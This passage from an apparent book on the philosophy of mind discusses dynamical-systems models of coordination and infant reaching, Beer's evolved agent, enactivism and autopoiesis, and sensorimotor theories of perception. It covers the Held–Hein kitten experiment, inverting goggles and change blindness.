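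In 1985 Kelso and the physicists Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz published an equation for these results. Its one variable, φ, is the relative phase, or how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 in the mirror pattern, also called in-phase, and π, or half a cycle, in the parallel pattern, also called out-of-phase. The equation is:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive numbers, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. At φ = 0 and φ = π both sines are zero, so either pattern will continue if nothing disturbs it. But real fingers are always slightly off. Suppose they are off the parallel pattern by a small amount ε, so that φ = π + ε. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, so the error changes at a rate of about (a − 4b)ε. If b/a is above 1/4, the error dies away. If b/a is below 1/4, the error grows and the fingers leave the pattern. For the mirror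 pattern the same calculation gives −(a + 4b)ε, so the error always dies away. The table shows both rates when a = 1.

| b/a | Rate for the parallel pattern | Rate for the mirror pattern | What the fingers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slow) | −3ε | −5ε | Keep up either pattern |
| 0.5 | −ε | −3ε | Keep up either pattern |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2ε | Parallel pattern about to fail |
| 0.1 (fast) | +0.6ε | −1.4ε | Keep up only the mirror pattern |

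The parallel pattern is an attractor at low speeds and stops being one at a critical speed, which is when people switch to the mirror pattern. The equation also accounts for Kelso's observation that people don't switch back when they slow down. The parallel pattern becomes stable again, but the fingers are already in the mirror pattern, which is also stable.

*Movement Coordination* (2009), an encyclopedia article, describes two further signs of the switch. Just before it happens, the rate for the parallel pattern is close to zero, so the fingers should wobble more and take longer to recover from a nudge. Kelso and his colleagues found both effects. Later researchers extended the model to coordination between an arm and a leg, and between two people. Two people who swing their legs while watching each other make the same kind of switch, though no nerves connect them.

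The equation is a simplification. Haken, Kelso and Bunz derived it from a model of two coupled oscillators in which b shrinks as the movements get smaller, and people's movements do get smaller as they speed up. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2025) note that the derivation relies on approximations, such as assuming that the size of the movements changes slowly, and they study the fuller model instead. The equation is still impressive because it predicts a sudden change of behaviour without any rule for when to change, though few people would call moving two fingers thinking.

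### Where the toy went

The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith applied the approach to infants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they followed four babies from the age of three weeks to one year as the babies learned to reach for toys. One baby, Gabriel, flapped his arms so energetically that he missed and had to learn to damp the movement. Another, Hannah, was quiet and had to learn to use enough force to lift her arm off her lap. Thelen argued that no plan in the genes or the brain could have specified the solution in advance, because it depended on each baby's energy and arm weight. This is a good argument against a fixed programme for reaching, but the evidence would also fit an inborn ability to learn from failed attempts.

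A more ambitious study examined a mistake that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had described in infants. An experimenter hides a toy several times in one place, A, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at B in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, infants between about seven and twelve months old often reach to A. Piaget thought that they did not yet understand that objects exist independently of the infants' own actions.

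Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the mistake without attributing any concept of an object, faulty or otherwise, to the infants. In their model, every direction in which the infant could reach has a level of activation, and the infant reaches where activation is highest. The hiding places themselves raise activation a little at A and B. Seeing the toy hidden at B raises it sharply there, but this effect fades within seconds. Each earlier reach to A has left a weaker trace that lasts longer. An infant allowed to reach at once therefore reaches to B, but after a delay the trace at A may be stronger, and the infant then reaches to A.

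On this account, the toy is unimportant and the mistake depends on the body's memory of earlier reaches. Smith, Thelen and their colleagues had found that infants make the same mistake when there is no hidden toy and the experimenter only waves the lids that cover the two places. When infants sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial, even those of eight and ten months reached correctly. A change of posture would not correct the mistake if it came from a lack of understanding of objects.

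These findings are strong evidence against Piaget's explanation of the mistake, but they do not show that infants have no concept of an object. In 1998 Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman reported that infants who reached to the wrong place still looked longer when a toy reappeared somewhere it could not have been. The model also fits poorly with van Gelder's conclusion about representation, because the trace at A is an inner state, left by an event, that guides the infant after the event is over.

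### Catching circles

Beer simulated every part of a categorization task in which an agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent is a disc that can move left or right while objects fall towards it one at a time. It has seven distance sensors pointing upwards in a narrow fan. Its nervous system has 14 artificial neurons, seven for the sensors, two for the motors and five in between. The neurons are connected in loops, so activity can persist after an input ends.

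Beer used a computer program to find the connections instead of designing them himself. The program made random changes to a population of networks over many generations and kept those that performed best on 24 test drops. The best agent scored 99.83% on those drops after 80 generations and 97.08% on 10,000 new drops from random positions.

This agent moves until it is under the object, then scans from side to side. If the object is a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent stops beneath it. If the object is a diamond, the agent starts the same way but pauses at the second change of direction and then moves away. Beer tested which feature mattered by adding the corners of the diamond to the circle one at a time. A corner on either side made the agent avoid the object, while the corner facing the agent made almost no difference, so the agent was responding mainly to width.

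He also replaced a circle with a diamond, or the reverse, at different points in the fall. The agent seemed committed to catching at some moments and uncommitted at later ones, and it settled only near the end of the movement. When he held the objects still at a short distance, the agent approached diamonds and avoided circles. Its ability to tell them apart therefore depended on the objects' fall as well as on its own scanning and network.

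Beer found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no combination of neurons that stood for width. The neurons between sensors and motors were active at several points in trials of both kinds. He could still explain how these neurons worked. He predicted, for example, that briefly cutting one connection at the right moment would make the agent avoid circles, and it did. This is the best example of what a dynamical explanation can achieve, but it comes from a system small enough to analyse completely. Even so, its equations have 16 variables, and Beer could examine the behaviour only by plotting a few of them at a time.

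### Whether the arm angle represents speed

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied to van Gelder that the governor contains a representation. He thinks of a representation as something that stands in for a thing outside it so that some user can respond to that thing. The arm angle stands in for the flywheel's speed, and the valve is the user. The governor works because the angle carries information about the speed in a form that can move the valve.

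Van Gelder's point about timing is a weak answer to this, since a thermometer that lags behind the temperature still represents it, slightly inaccurately. Coupling does not rule out representation either, since a thermostat's reading affects the room it measures. The psychologist François Tonneau traces the dispute to the two sides' different notions of representation. If a representation is an inner state that a system uses in place of something else, the arm angle is one. But it is not a symbol, because the governor does not combine it with other symbols or apply rules to its shape, and the angle could not be used to think about a different engine.

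Bechtel's point therefore does little to support symbolic AI, which needs symbols that a system can combine without limit. Beer also objects that if "representation" covers any inner state that varies with something outside, the claim that minds have representations is no longer very informative.

### Things that are absent or abstract

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued against generalising from governors and simple robots, because the things these systems respond to are always present and physically simple. They contrasted these cases with two kinds of problem they called "representation-hungry". The first, which Kirsh had raised against Brooks, involves things that are absent, imaginary or only possible, such as next week's journey. The second involves things that are present but share no simple physical feature. For example, a burglar looking for valuables has to treat a ring,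 a stamp and a signed letter alike.

Beer conceded some truth in this criticism of his agent, which always had the object in view. But he answered that acting on what is absent strictly requires only an inner state that changes more slowly than the surroundings. Such a state can carry the effects of past events forward and let the system prepare for later ones. Some philosophers have added that experience may simply change a creature so that it acts appropriately, without leaving anything inside it that represents the absent thing.

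These replies work for the infants, whose earlier reaches pull their arms towards A. They work less well for someone planning a journey, who can compare two trains, reject one, and use the same information to tell a friend when to arrive. An inner state that plays all these roles is a representation in Clark and Toribio's sense, even if equations describe how it changes. To explain the burglar's behaviour, the dynamicist needs an inner state that rings, stamps and letters all produce and that leads to the same actions, and this state would stand for value.

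In a comment on Beer's paper, Clark (2004) imagined a child playing the catching task as a video game. If told to start catching diamonds, the child would do so at once, whereas Beer would have to evolve a new network. Dynamical models could in principle treat an instruction as one more influence, as the infant model treats a cue, but they would still have to explain how a child can respond to so many different instructions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (1998), in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, compared the dispute with one in evolutionary biology about whether structure or change comes first. She thought an account of cognition needed both, and that the important problem was how structures that process information can arise within a complex dynamical system.

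## Enactivism and the living body

Enactivists trace thinking to a body's interactions with its surroundings, and many of them believe that minds begin with a difference between a living cell and Watt's governor. A mechanic can restart the governor if it fails, but a cell that stops working falls apart.

### A cell that makes its own boundary

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the minimal organisation of a living thing. Their standard example was a single cell. Reactions inside the cell produce the molecules of its membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules together, so the reactions can continue and repair the membrane, and neither would last long without the other.

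An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep the network running and mark it off from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars, not the factory itself. A candle flame melts the wax that fuels it, but it is not autopoietic either because it makes no boundary. Varela objected when people applied the term to social institutions. He proposed "autonomy" for the wider class of networks whose processes depend on one another and form a distinct unit, which includes the nervous system and the immune system.

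The philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, had already contrasted an organism with a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Jonas thought metabolism therefore gives an organism a concern of its own, which at a minimum is to go on existing.

### Different worlds of colour

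Varela, Thompson and Rosch named enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They wrote that cognition is "not the representation of a pregiven world by a pregiven mind". They also rejected the opposite idea, that the mind invents its world. In their view, an animal's body and history help determine what there is for it to perceive, and its surroundings in turn shape the animal.

Varela and his co-authors used colour as their main example. Human colour vision has three dimensions, but goldfish and pigeons have four, and some birds may have five. Mapping four dimensions of difference onto three loses some of the differences, so these animals do not simply see more shades of the colours we see. Varela and his co-authors suggested imagining that every colour also flickered at some rate. "Pink" would then no longer pick out a single colour, and people would have to say something like "rapid pink".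 They concluded that different evolutionary histories have brought forth different worlds of colour.

They considered the objection that there is one world and each species has adapted to the features that matter in its niche. They replied that evolution does not fit animals optimally to anything. A single gene often affects several traits, so selection cannot perfect each trait separately. One family of salamanders has kept nearly the same skeleton for more than fifty million years, while its predators and food changed dramatically. On their account, evolution keeps whatever is good enough to survive.

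This is a good reply to the view that our colour vision is the best solution to a problem, but a weaker reply to the belief in one independent world, since a sense organ may fit such a world badly. Some birds can see ultraviolet light, and petals reflect that light whether or not any animal can see it.

The philosopher Alva Noë, who also calls his theory of perception enactive, long resisted the stronger claim that a creature helps to bring forth its world. "We make experience, not the world," he wrote. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, answers partly with examples of animals and plants that alter their surroundings by building nests and dams, casting shade or changing the soil. These organisms literally make part of their world, but only the part they alter. Thompson also explains that by "world" he means the setting in which things show up as meaningful for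 a creature, not the universe that physics describes. The claim is much easier to accept in that sense, because nothing could be meaningful for a creature that did not exist.

### Sugar and survival

Enactivists often illustrate the origin of meaning with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors respond to sugar, and its internal chemistry in effect compares the present level with the level a few seconds earlier. When the level is rising, the bacterium tumbles later, so its runs up the gradient are longer than its runs down, and it ends up where there is more sugar.

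Enactivists call it *sense-making* when a creature responds to things according to what they mean for its continued existence. Sugar, for example, is food only for a creature that can use it. Varela (1997) wrote that living systems "bring forth significance" in this way.

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone cannot explain how conditions can be better or worse for a living system. A system either is autopoietic or is not, so anything a cell survives is equally acceptable, and anything that destroys it leaves no cell for it to be bad for. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store stands at 40 and is losing 5 units a minute. At that rate the cell has six minutes to live, but by the standard of autopoiesis it is doing as well as a cell whose store is rising, because both are alive.

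Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect whether its state is moving towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and can act to reverse a dangerous trend. If the cell registers the loss and swims to richer water, it treats the loss as bad while it can still respond. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider "autopoietic enactivism" a misleading label for their view because of such additions.

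The bacterium supports the enactivist account less clearly than it first seems to. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swam towards the sugar galactose even when a mutation had left them almost unable to digest it. Their receptors steered them regardless of what their metabolism needed. Enactivists can point to other bacteria that steer by the state of their own metabolism. They could also say that *E. coli* has these receptors because galactose fed its ancestors, but that explains the behaviour by evolutionary history, and enactivists wanted to explain meaning by how a creature maintains itself now.

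### Why sensors and wheels are not enough

Varela and his co-authors had cited Brooks's robots as an example of enactive AI. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, set a stricter standard. They argued that an artificial agent must meet two requirements before anything can have meaning for it:

1. It must generate its own identity, as a cell does by producing the parts that produce it.
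2. It must actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings so as to stay within the limits of its own survival.

They called the first requirement the hard problem of enactive AI. An engineer cannot meet it by designing the agent, because the agent's identity would then come from the engineer. Artificial evolution, which Beer used for his circle-catcher, has the same problem, because someone has to specify the individuals that the program varies and selects. The engineer would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself.

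Froese and Ziemke examined several machines that seem to have goals.

| Machine | What it does | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with "hunger" and "thirst" signals | Changes its behaviour when the signals change | Only an observer interprets the signals as hunger and thirst |
| Imaginary robot on a table | Keeps moving without falling off | The experimenter chose this limit, and could add "stay on the left half" without making any difference to the robot |
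| EcoBot-II | Uses microbes to turn biomass into electricity | The microbes metabolise, but the robot does not produce itself and stays the same robot when it runs out of power |

A simulated robot that Di Paolo built in 2000 came closer to meeting the second requirement. It moved towards lights, and each of its artificial neurons had a range of healthy activity. When a neuron left its range, the strengths of its incoming connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, so the robot turned away from lights. This pushed its neurons out of their ranges, and the connections kept changing until, in some versions, the robot approached lights again. It had never encountered swapped sensors during its evolution. But Di Paolo had imposed the ranges, and the neurons might have returned to them without the robot approaching lights again.

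These examples show that calling a signal "hunger" does not make a machine hungry, but not that self-production would supply what is missing. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that the second claim does not follow logically, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it fits with the rest of the theory.

### Whether an agent has to be alive

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who devised the robot on the table, thought that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit. On that definition, autopoiesis is not necessary for cognition. They also described a simple chemical system that produced itself but had nothing one could call sensation or action, and concluded that autopoiesis is not sufficient either. Froese and Ziemke accept the second conclusion but reject the first, because Bourgine and Stewart let an outsider choose the limit.

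Another case casts doubt on whether metabolism is necessary for having concerns. If medicine made someone invulnerable, so that she no longer had to eat, breathe or avoid danger to survive, she would presumably still want to know how a novel ended. An enactivist could reply that she acquired her interests while she was vulnerable. That may be true, but then metabolism matters as a source of concerns, and a machine might acquire them in some other way.

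Enactivists disagree about whether a computer simulation of a self-producing (autopoietic) system could itself be self-producing. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* proposes engineering *precariousness*, meaning that an agent's continued existence is at risk and depends on what it does. According to the paper, existing computer models of autopoiesis have precariousness and a body but no language, while chatbots that remember their users have only language. Its proposal requires all three in the same agent.

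A program could simulate a cell whose membrane decays unless simulated reactions repair it. A sceptic could object that the membrane decays only because a programmer wrote that rule, and that the computer would otherwise hold the numbers in memory indefinitely, but a real membrane also decays under laws that the cell did not choose. Varela's definition of autonomy concerns only how processes depend on one another, and Froese and Ziemke require a self-made identity only "at some level of description". The simulated cell seems to meet both conditions. Anyone who still excludes it must explain what real chemistry adds, which is the position Searle was in when he appealed to the causal powers of the brain. Defining life by its organisation brings enactivism closer to functionalism than its advocates usually admit.

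### From bacteria to mathematics

A bacterium succeeds if it survives, but survival cannot explain what makes a mathematical proof correct, because a person can starve after writing a valid proof or stay alive because of a false belief. The program Logic Theorist also found valid proofs, although it had no life to maintain. An enactivist would say that those proofs meant something only to the program's users.

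In *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013), the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds, including those of animals and much of our own, have no *content*. A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. A standard way to explain content is through covariation, in which one thing varies reliably with another, as the number of rings in a trunk varies with the age of the tree. But if odd weather produces an extra ring, the ring count is not false, because it never represented the tree as being a certain age.

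Hutto and Myin call the challenge of explaining content in scientific terms the Hard Problem of Content. They argue that appealing to biological function does not solve it. A frog's visual system has the function of helping it catch flies, and it can fail to do so. But biology does not determine whether the frog's inner state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", because in its pond these usually go together. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin propose that content arose when people began to take part in shared practices, above all language, with public standards of correctness.

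Critics say that this argument proves too much. If nothing in nature could give a frog's state content, it is hard to see how people without content could have created it by exchanging sounds. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences that their rivals leave out, but this only indicates where an explanation might be found. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review that shares the book's title, Roberts (2013) finds it surprising that they say so little about language after demanding so much of other theories. He also doubts that they can explain illusions. When a straight stick looks bent in water, it is natural to call the experience inaccurate, but an experience without content cannot be inaccurate.

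Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses Hutto and Myin of applying a double standard to language and to basic minds. He also points out that theories of content have long used more than covariation. A map resembles a city in structure, and someone can use it to reach a street they cannot see. Toto, the robot that stored landmarks as a network, used its network in this way, and a new wall across a corridor would have made the network wrong. The network therefore seems to be a simple representation that can be mistaken without language. Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, argues instead that behaviour-based robots can do without representations but human memory cannot.

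### The line between living and non-living things

Descartes separated human beings from animals and machines. Enactivists who base mind on life group people with animals and bacteria, and separate them all from machines. This distinction does not divide the world into two substances, since cells and robots consist of the same sort of matter, and a chemist who built a living cell would have made living matter from nonliving matter. But it has some of the same effect as Descartes's distinction in arguments about machines, because it denies that a robot has a mind on the basis of what the robot is, however well it behaves.

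The line is also controversial among people who accept autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela originally described living systems as machines without purposes, but Varela later changed his mind. *Living systems* asks whether living things differ enough from the rest of nature to justify describing them in terms of purpose, which scientists avoid for most natural phenomena. Barrett asks whether enactivists have found real purpose in organisms or only a better explanation of why organisms seem to have it. Hutto and Myin's theory also has a gap, between minds with content and minds without it. Carl Sachs, a philosopher sympathetic to their view, called the problem of how the two work together a descendant of the Cartesian mind-body problem.

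Michael Wheeler argued that enactivism conflicts with the extended mind. If mind reaches only as far as life, and life stops at the organism's boundary, Otto's notebook cannot be part of his mind. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2010) agreed that the two conflict but thought Wheeler's reasons were wrong. Self-maintenance can extend beyond the skin. Some insects breathe underwater from a bubble of air they carry down with them, and would drown without it.

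Life may matter to consciousness even if intelligence does not depend on it. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, but he grants that present AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways". An enactivist who equates cognition with sense-making has to deny this and say that a machine without a life to maintain does not think at all, whatever problems it solves. Seth needs to claim only that such a machine feels nothing. The machine's success at new problems is evidence against the enactivist, because it shows intelligent behaviour without life, but it is little evidence of whether the machine has experiences. Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about intelligent action, so a symbol system could still be sufficient for intelligence even if Seth is right about consciousness.

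## Perception as something the body does

Alva Noë's enactive theory of perception starts from the movement of eyes and hands instead of metabolism, so it could in principle apply to a robot. Pace (2005), reviewing Noë's book *Action in Perception*, contrasts the theory with traditional ones, in which perception provides input to action and thought but is not itself a kind of action. The most fully developed of these traditional theories was David Marr's.

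### From a flat image to a solid object

Marr, who worked at MIT, set out his theory in *Vision*, which appeared in 1982, two years after his death. He described seeing as a series of computations that turn one inner description into another. For a mug on a table, the descriptions would be these:

1. The image records how bright the light is at each point on the retina.
2. The *primal sketch* marks the places where brightness changes sharply, such as the mug's outline and the edge of its shadow.
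3. The *2½-D sketch* records how far each visible patch of surface is from the viewer and which way it slants.
4. The *3-D model* describes the mug's whole shape, perhaps as a cylinder with a loop on one side, in a way that does not depend on where the viewer stands.

Shakey's camera program did a crude version of this job when it turned pictures of painted blocks into a list of facts.

Infinitely many scenes could produce any one pattern of light on the retina, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "inverse optics" problem. An ellipse half as high as it is wide might come from an oval dish that faces the viewer or from a round plate tilted away by 60 degrees. Marr's answer was that the visual system relies on assumptions that are usually true, such as that surfaces are mostly smooth. His colleague Shimon Ullman showed in 1979 that if an object is assumed to be rigid, three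 distant views of four of its points, not all in one plane, fix their arrangement in depth, apart from a possible mirror reversal.

### Gibson's moving observer

The psychologist James Gibson thought that the brain would have to add assumptions to what the eye receives only if the eye stayed still, like a camera on a tripod. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that the light reaching a moving animal is enough to specify the layout of its surroundings. Most of the pattern of light changes as the animal moves, but certain relations in it stay constant. Gibson called these *invariants* and held that animals pick them up directly.

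The angle a box fills in an observer's view is roughly its width divided by its distance. A box 1 metre wide and 10 metres away fills about 0.1 radians, and so does a box 2 metres wide and 20 metres away, so a still eye could not tell them apart by angle alone. If the observer walks 2 metres forward, the nearer box fills about 0.125 radians (1/8) and the farther one about 0.111 (2/18), so the observer can now distinguish them.

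In 1976 David Lee, a psychologist who built on Gibson's work, found a way to calculate when an approaching object will arrive without knowing its size or distance. A ball of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d. If it approaches at a steady speed v, the angle grows at a rate of wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time left before the ball arrives. If the angle is 0.1 radians and is growing by 0.05 radians per second, the ball will arrive in two seconds, whatever its size or speed.

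Gibson also held that animals perceive what things allow them to do. He coined the word *affordance* for an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular body. For example, an adult can sit on a chair but a baby can't. In 1984 William Warren asked short and tall men to judge which stairs they could climb without using their hands. Both groups judged that they could climb steps up to about 0.88 times their leg length.

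Marr admired Gibson for asking how animals perceive the real world, but thought Gibson had vastly underrated how hard it is to detect invariants. Lee's formula specifies what there is to detect, but something in the animal still has to respond to the angle and its rate of growth. Gibson could answer that a system can respond to the ratio between them without calculating it, much as Watt's governor responds to speed. This is plausible for an approaching ball but less so for one of Gibson's own examples, a postbox that affords posting letters, because the light from a working postbox may be the same as the light from one that is no longer emptied.

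### Knowing what would change

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and Noë combined Gibson's moving observer with an account of what it is like to see. O’Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, imagine engineers who are steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The lights and dials no longer make sense. The engineers can still work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms, by pressing buttons and watching how the signals change. The brain, they argue, is in a similar position. Their theory goes like this:

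1. Nerve signals from the eye and the ear are alike in kind, so nothing in the signals themselves makes some visual and others auditory.
2. They differ in how they change with movement. Closing the eyes blanks the signals from the eyes but not those from the ears, and turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. O'Regan and Noë call such laws *sensorimotor contingencies*.
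3. Some of these laws depend on the sense organ, and others on the object. The front of a mug hides the back until the viewer moves round it.
4. Through experience, the brain becomes attuned to these laws. The knowledge is practical, and few people could state it.
5. To see is to explore the surroundings while exercising this knowledge.
6. A person is aware of a feature when they also use this exercise of knowledge in thinking, planning or speaking. Drivers deep in conversation may steer correctly behind a red car without being aware that it is red.

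Their best example is a straight line. When a viewer looks at the middle of a long horizontal line and then looks up, the line's image falls on different receptors and bends into a different arc. If the line is long enough, moving the eye along it keeps the image on the same receptors, so the input does not change. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, because the line would produce the same scrambled signals before and after the movement. The brain could therefore tell that the line is straight without containing anything straight.

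On this theory, feeling that a sponge is soft consists in knowing, as one presses it, that it will give way, rather than in any single sensation in the fingers. In *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë extends the idea to things out of view. Someone looking at a tomato has a sense that its back is there, which Noë attributes to their practical grasp that stepping to the side would bring it into view. People do not feel that they see the objects inside a closed box, even though they could open it, because blinking or moving their eyes does not change the sensory input they get from those objects.

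O'Regan and Noë argue that finding pictures in the brain would not explain sight. They imagine a tiny projection room in a monkey's pineal gland, the organ that Descartes made the seat of the soul, with a screen that shows exactly what the monkey sees. Scientists would still have to explain how the picture on the screen produced seeing. Blackmore (2001), in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, called their theory the best attempt yet to explain visual consciousness without a "Cartesian theatre", Daniel Dennett's name for an imagined place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner spectator.

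O'Regan and Noë apply their theory to machines. In their view, a missile guidance system that tracks a dodging plane has mastered the relevant laws, and it would have visual awareness if it used that mastery for thought and planning.

### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with pairs of kittens, most of which they had kept in the dark for the first two or three months. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked in a harness around the inside of a striped drum. Bars and chains carried the other kitten around in a small gondola, copying the walker's turns. Both kittens therefore saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten's view changed because of its own steps.

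After about ten days, the walkers reached out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. On a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other, they always chose the shallow side. The passengers did not reach out their paws, and they chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of running about in a lit room, the passengers behaved normally.

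The passengers might simply have been bored or passive. Hein, Held and a colleague tested this in 1970 by having the same kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other. It later guided its movements well only with the eye it had walked with. But Richard Walk and his colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens kept from walking could learn to avoid the deep side if they watched something interesting, such as moving toy cars. Walking therefore helps kittens use their eyes, perhaps partly by making them pay attention, but it may not be necessary. The tests measured how well kittens guided their movements, so they don't show whether the stripes looked any different to the passengers.

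### Seeing with the skin

From the late 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built devices that turned a television picture into a pattern of touch. In one version, 400 vibrators pressed against a blind person's back, and each buzzed according to the brightness of one part of the picture. O'Regan and Noë report that people mostly failed to identify objects in front of a fixed camera. Once they could move the camera themselves, they succeeded, and they began to locate the objects in front of them instead of on their skin. When someone moved the zoom control without warning, one experienced user threw up his arms and leaned back, as if something were rushing at him from the front, though the vibrators were on his back.

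A simpler device has a single light sensor on the forefinger that triggers a beep or a buzz when it points at a lamp. Sweeping the finger sideways reveals the lamp's direction, and swinging it in an arc around the lamp reveals the distance. Users soon stop noticing the buzz and report perceiving a lamp. One buzzing spot cannot form a picture, so the information must come from the lawful link between where the user points and when the device buzzes.

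These devices are good evidence that people can learn to use a new kind of input through active exploration. It is less clear whether the users *see*. They can still feel the vibrations when they attend to them, and some were disappointed to feel no emotion when shown pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë answer that sight comes in degrees, and that emotional responses may depend on the senses a person had when attachments formed.

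Ron Kupers and his colleagues trained blind people to use a sensory substitution device that stimulates the tongue. In 2006 they reported that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex then made some of the trained participants feel tingling on the tongue. This supports the claim that the brain area involved does not determine which sense an experience belongs to. But the participants described a feeling of touch, even though they had learned to use the device to recognise shapes.

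### Two weeks upside down

Goggles that invert the visual field change the laws that link movement and sight. If how things look depends on mastering those laws, the world should look upright again once the wearer has mastered the new ones.

*The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with inverting goggles that Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran in Innsbruck from the 1930s. At first, wearers held a cup upside down for someone to fill. By the fifth day, objects turned upright when wearers traced their shapes by hand. From the sixth day, according to Sachse and colleagues, wearers saw everything upright permanently and behaved correctly. When they took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes.

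O'Regan and Noë found the intermediate stages of adaptation more telling. One of Kohler's observers, who wore goggles that swapped left and right, came to see cars driving on the correct side of the road while their number plates still appeared in mirror writing. This is hard to explain if vision relies on a single inner picture, because the car and its plate should flip together. It makes sense if the wearer learns the laws for locating things separately from the laws for reading.

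In 1999, researchers in Frankfurt tried to reproduce the return of upright vision by having four men wear inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. The men could walk without a stick by the third day and later rode bicycles, but none said that the world had turned upright, even while touching what they saw. The researchers also tested them with shaded discs. A disc that is bright at the top usually looks like a bump, because people assume that light comes from above, and it looks like a dent when inverted. Three of the men saw these shapes as inverted throughout, and the fourth became inconsistent from the fifth day. Brain scans showed no change in how the early visual areas mapped the scene.

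The shading test may detect only an early stage of vision, which could stay inverted after later stages had adapted. The men's own reports are harder to explain this way. O'Regan and Noë could say that ten days were too few, since building a model from bricks still took twice as long on the last day as before the experiment, and Kohler wore goggles for 124 days. But if every failure to see upright counts as incomplete mastery, their theory no longer predicts when the world will look upright. The Frankfurt results better support the view that people can learn new movements without a change in how things look.

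### Missing what is in plain view

O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain does not need a detailed inner picture, because the world serves as an "outside memory" that the eyes can consult at any moment. They compare the impression of seeing everything at once to the light in a refrigerator, which always seems to be on because it is on whenever anyone looks.

This idea led to experiments on *change blindness*. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark showed people a photograph alternating with an altered copy. Each picture appeared for about a quarter of a second, followed by a brief blank screen. Without the blank, people spotted the change in about a second, because the flicker at that spot drew their attention. With the blank, they took about five seconds to find a change to something people had described as important and about eleven to find a change to something less important, though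 some of these changes were large.

Other experiments gave similar results. Two of eight professional pilots in a flight simulator landed through a jet parked on the runway. When people searched an unchanging display of symbols up to 350 times for different targets, their searches got no more efficient, as if they were seeing it afresh each time.

Some writers concluded that the rich visual world is a grand illusion. Noë, Pessoa and Thompson (2000), in *Beyond the grand illusion*, replied that people can perceive a detailed environment without having a detailed picture of it in their heads. They are right, because ordinary viewers believe that the room around them is full of detail, and that belief is true.

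The experiments are weaker evidence that the brain stores no detail, because someone may retain both versions of a scene and never compare them. In 2002 Daniel Simons and his colleagues had an experimenter with a basketball ask passers-by for directions, while confederates walked between them and took the ball away. Few people mentioned the change, but when asked directly about a ball, many remembered it and could describe its unusual colours. In the same year Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson found that people who had looked at an object in a picture could later distinguish it from a similar one well above chance, even after looking at many other things.

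### Whether movement is a cause or a part

The philosopher Ned Block argued that Noë had mistaken a cause of experience for something that constitutes it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Noë's evidence shows that the way people move, or have moved, affects what they experience.
2. Movement would also affect experience if it merely changed the brain and the state of the brain settled the experience.
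3. So the evidence does not favour the view that bodily skill is part of experience.
4. People have experiences when they are not exploring anything, as in dreams.
5. So experience probably depends directly on the brain alone, and on the body only as a cause.

Prinz (2006) objected to seven lines of evidence in Noë's book, including inverting lenses and change blindness, and concluded that the relation between vision and action is causal. The first three steps are sound. The kittens, for instance, show that walking helps vision develop, which neither side denies.

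O'Regan and Noë answer the conclusion by comparing seeing to dancing with a partner. Dancing requires a brain, but the same posture can belong to different dances, depending on what the partner does. They say the same brain state can likewise underlie different experiences. The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because everyone agrees that a dance with a partner includes the partner, while Block denies that an experience of a tomato includes the tomato.

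In reply to the fourth step, they argue that dreams do not require pictures in the head and are unstable. The writing on a card, for example, changes each time the dreamer looks at it, which suggests that the brain cannot keep a scene steady without access to the outside world. Even if this explains the instability, the dreamer still has a visual experience while lying still with closed eyes.

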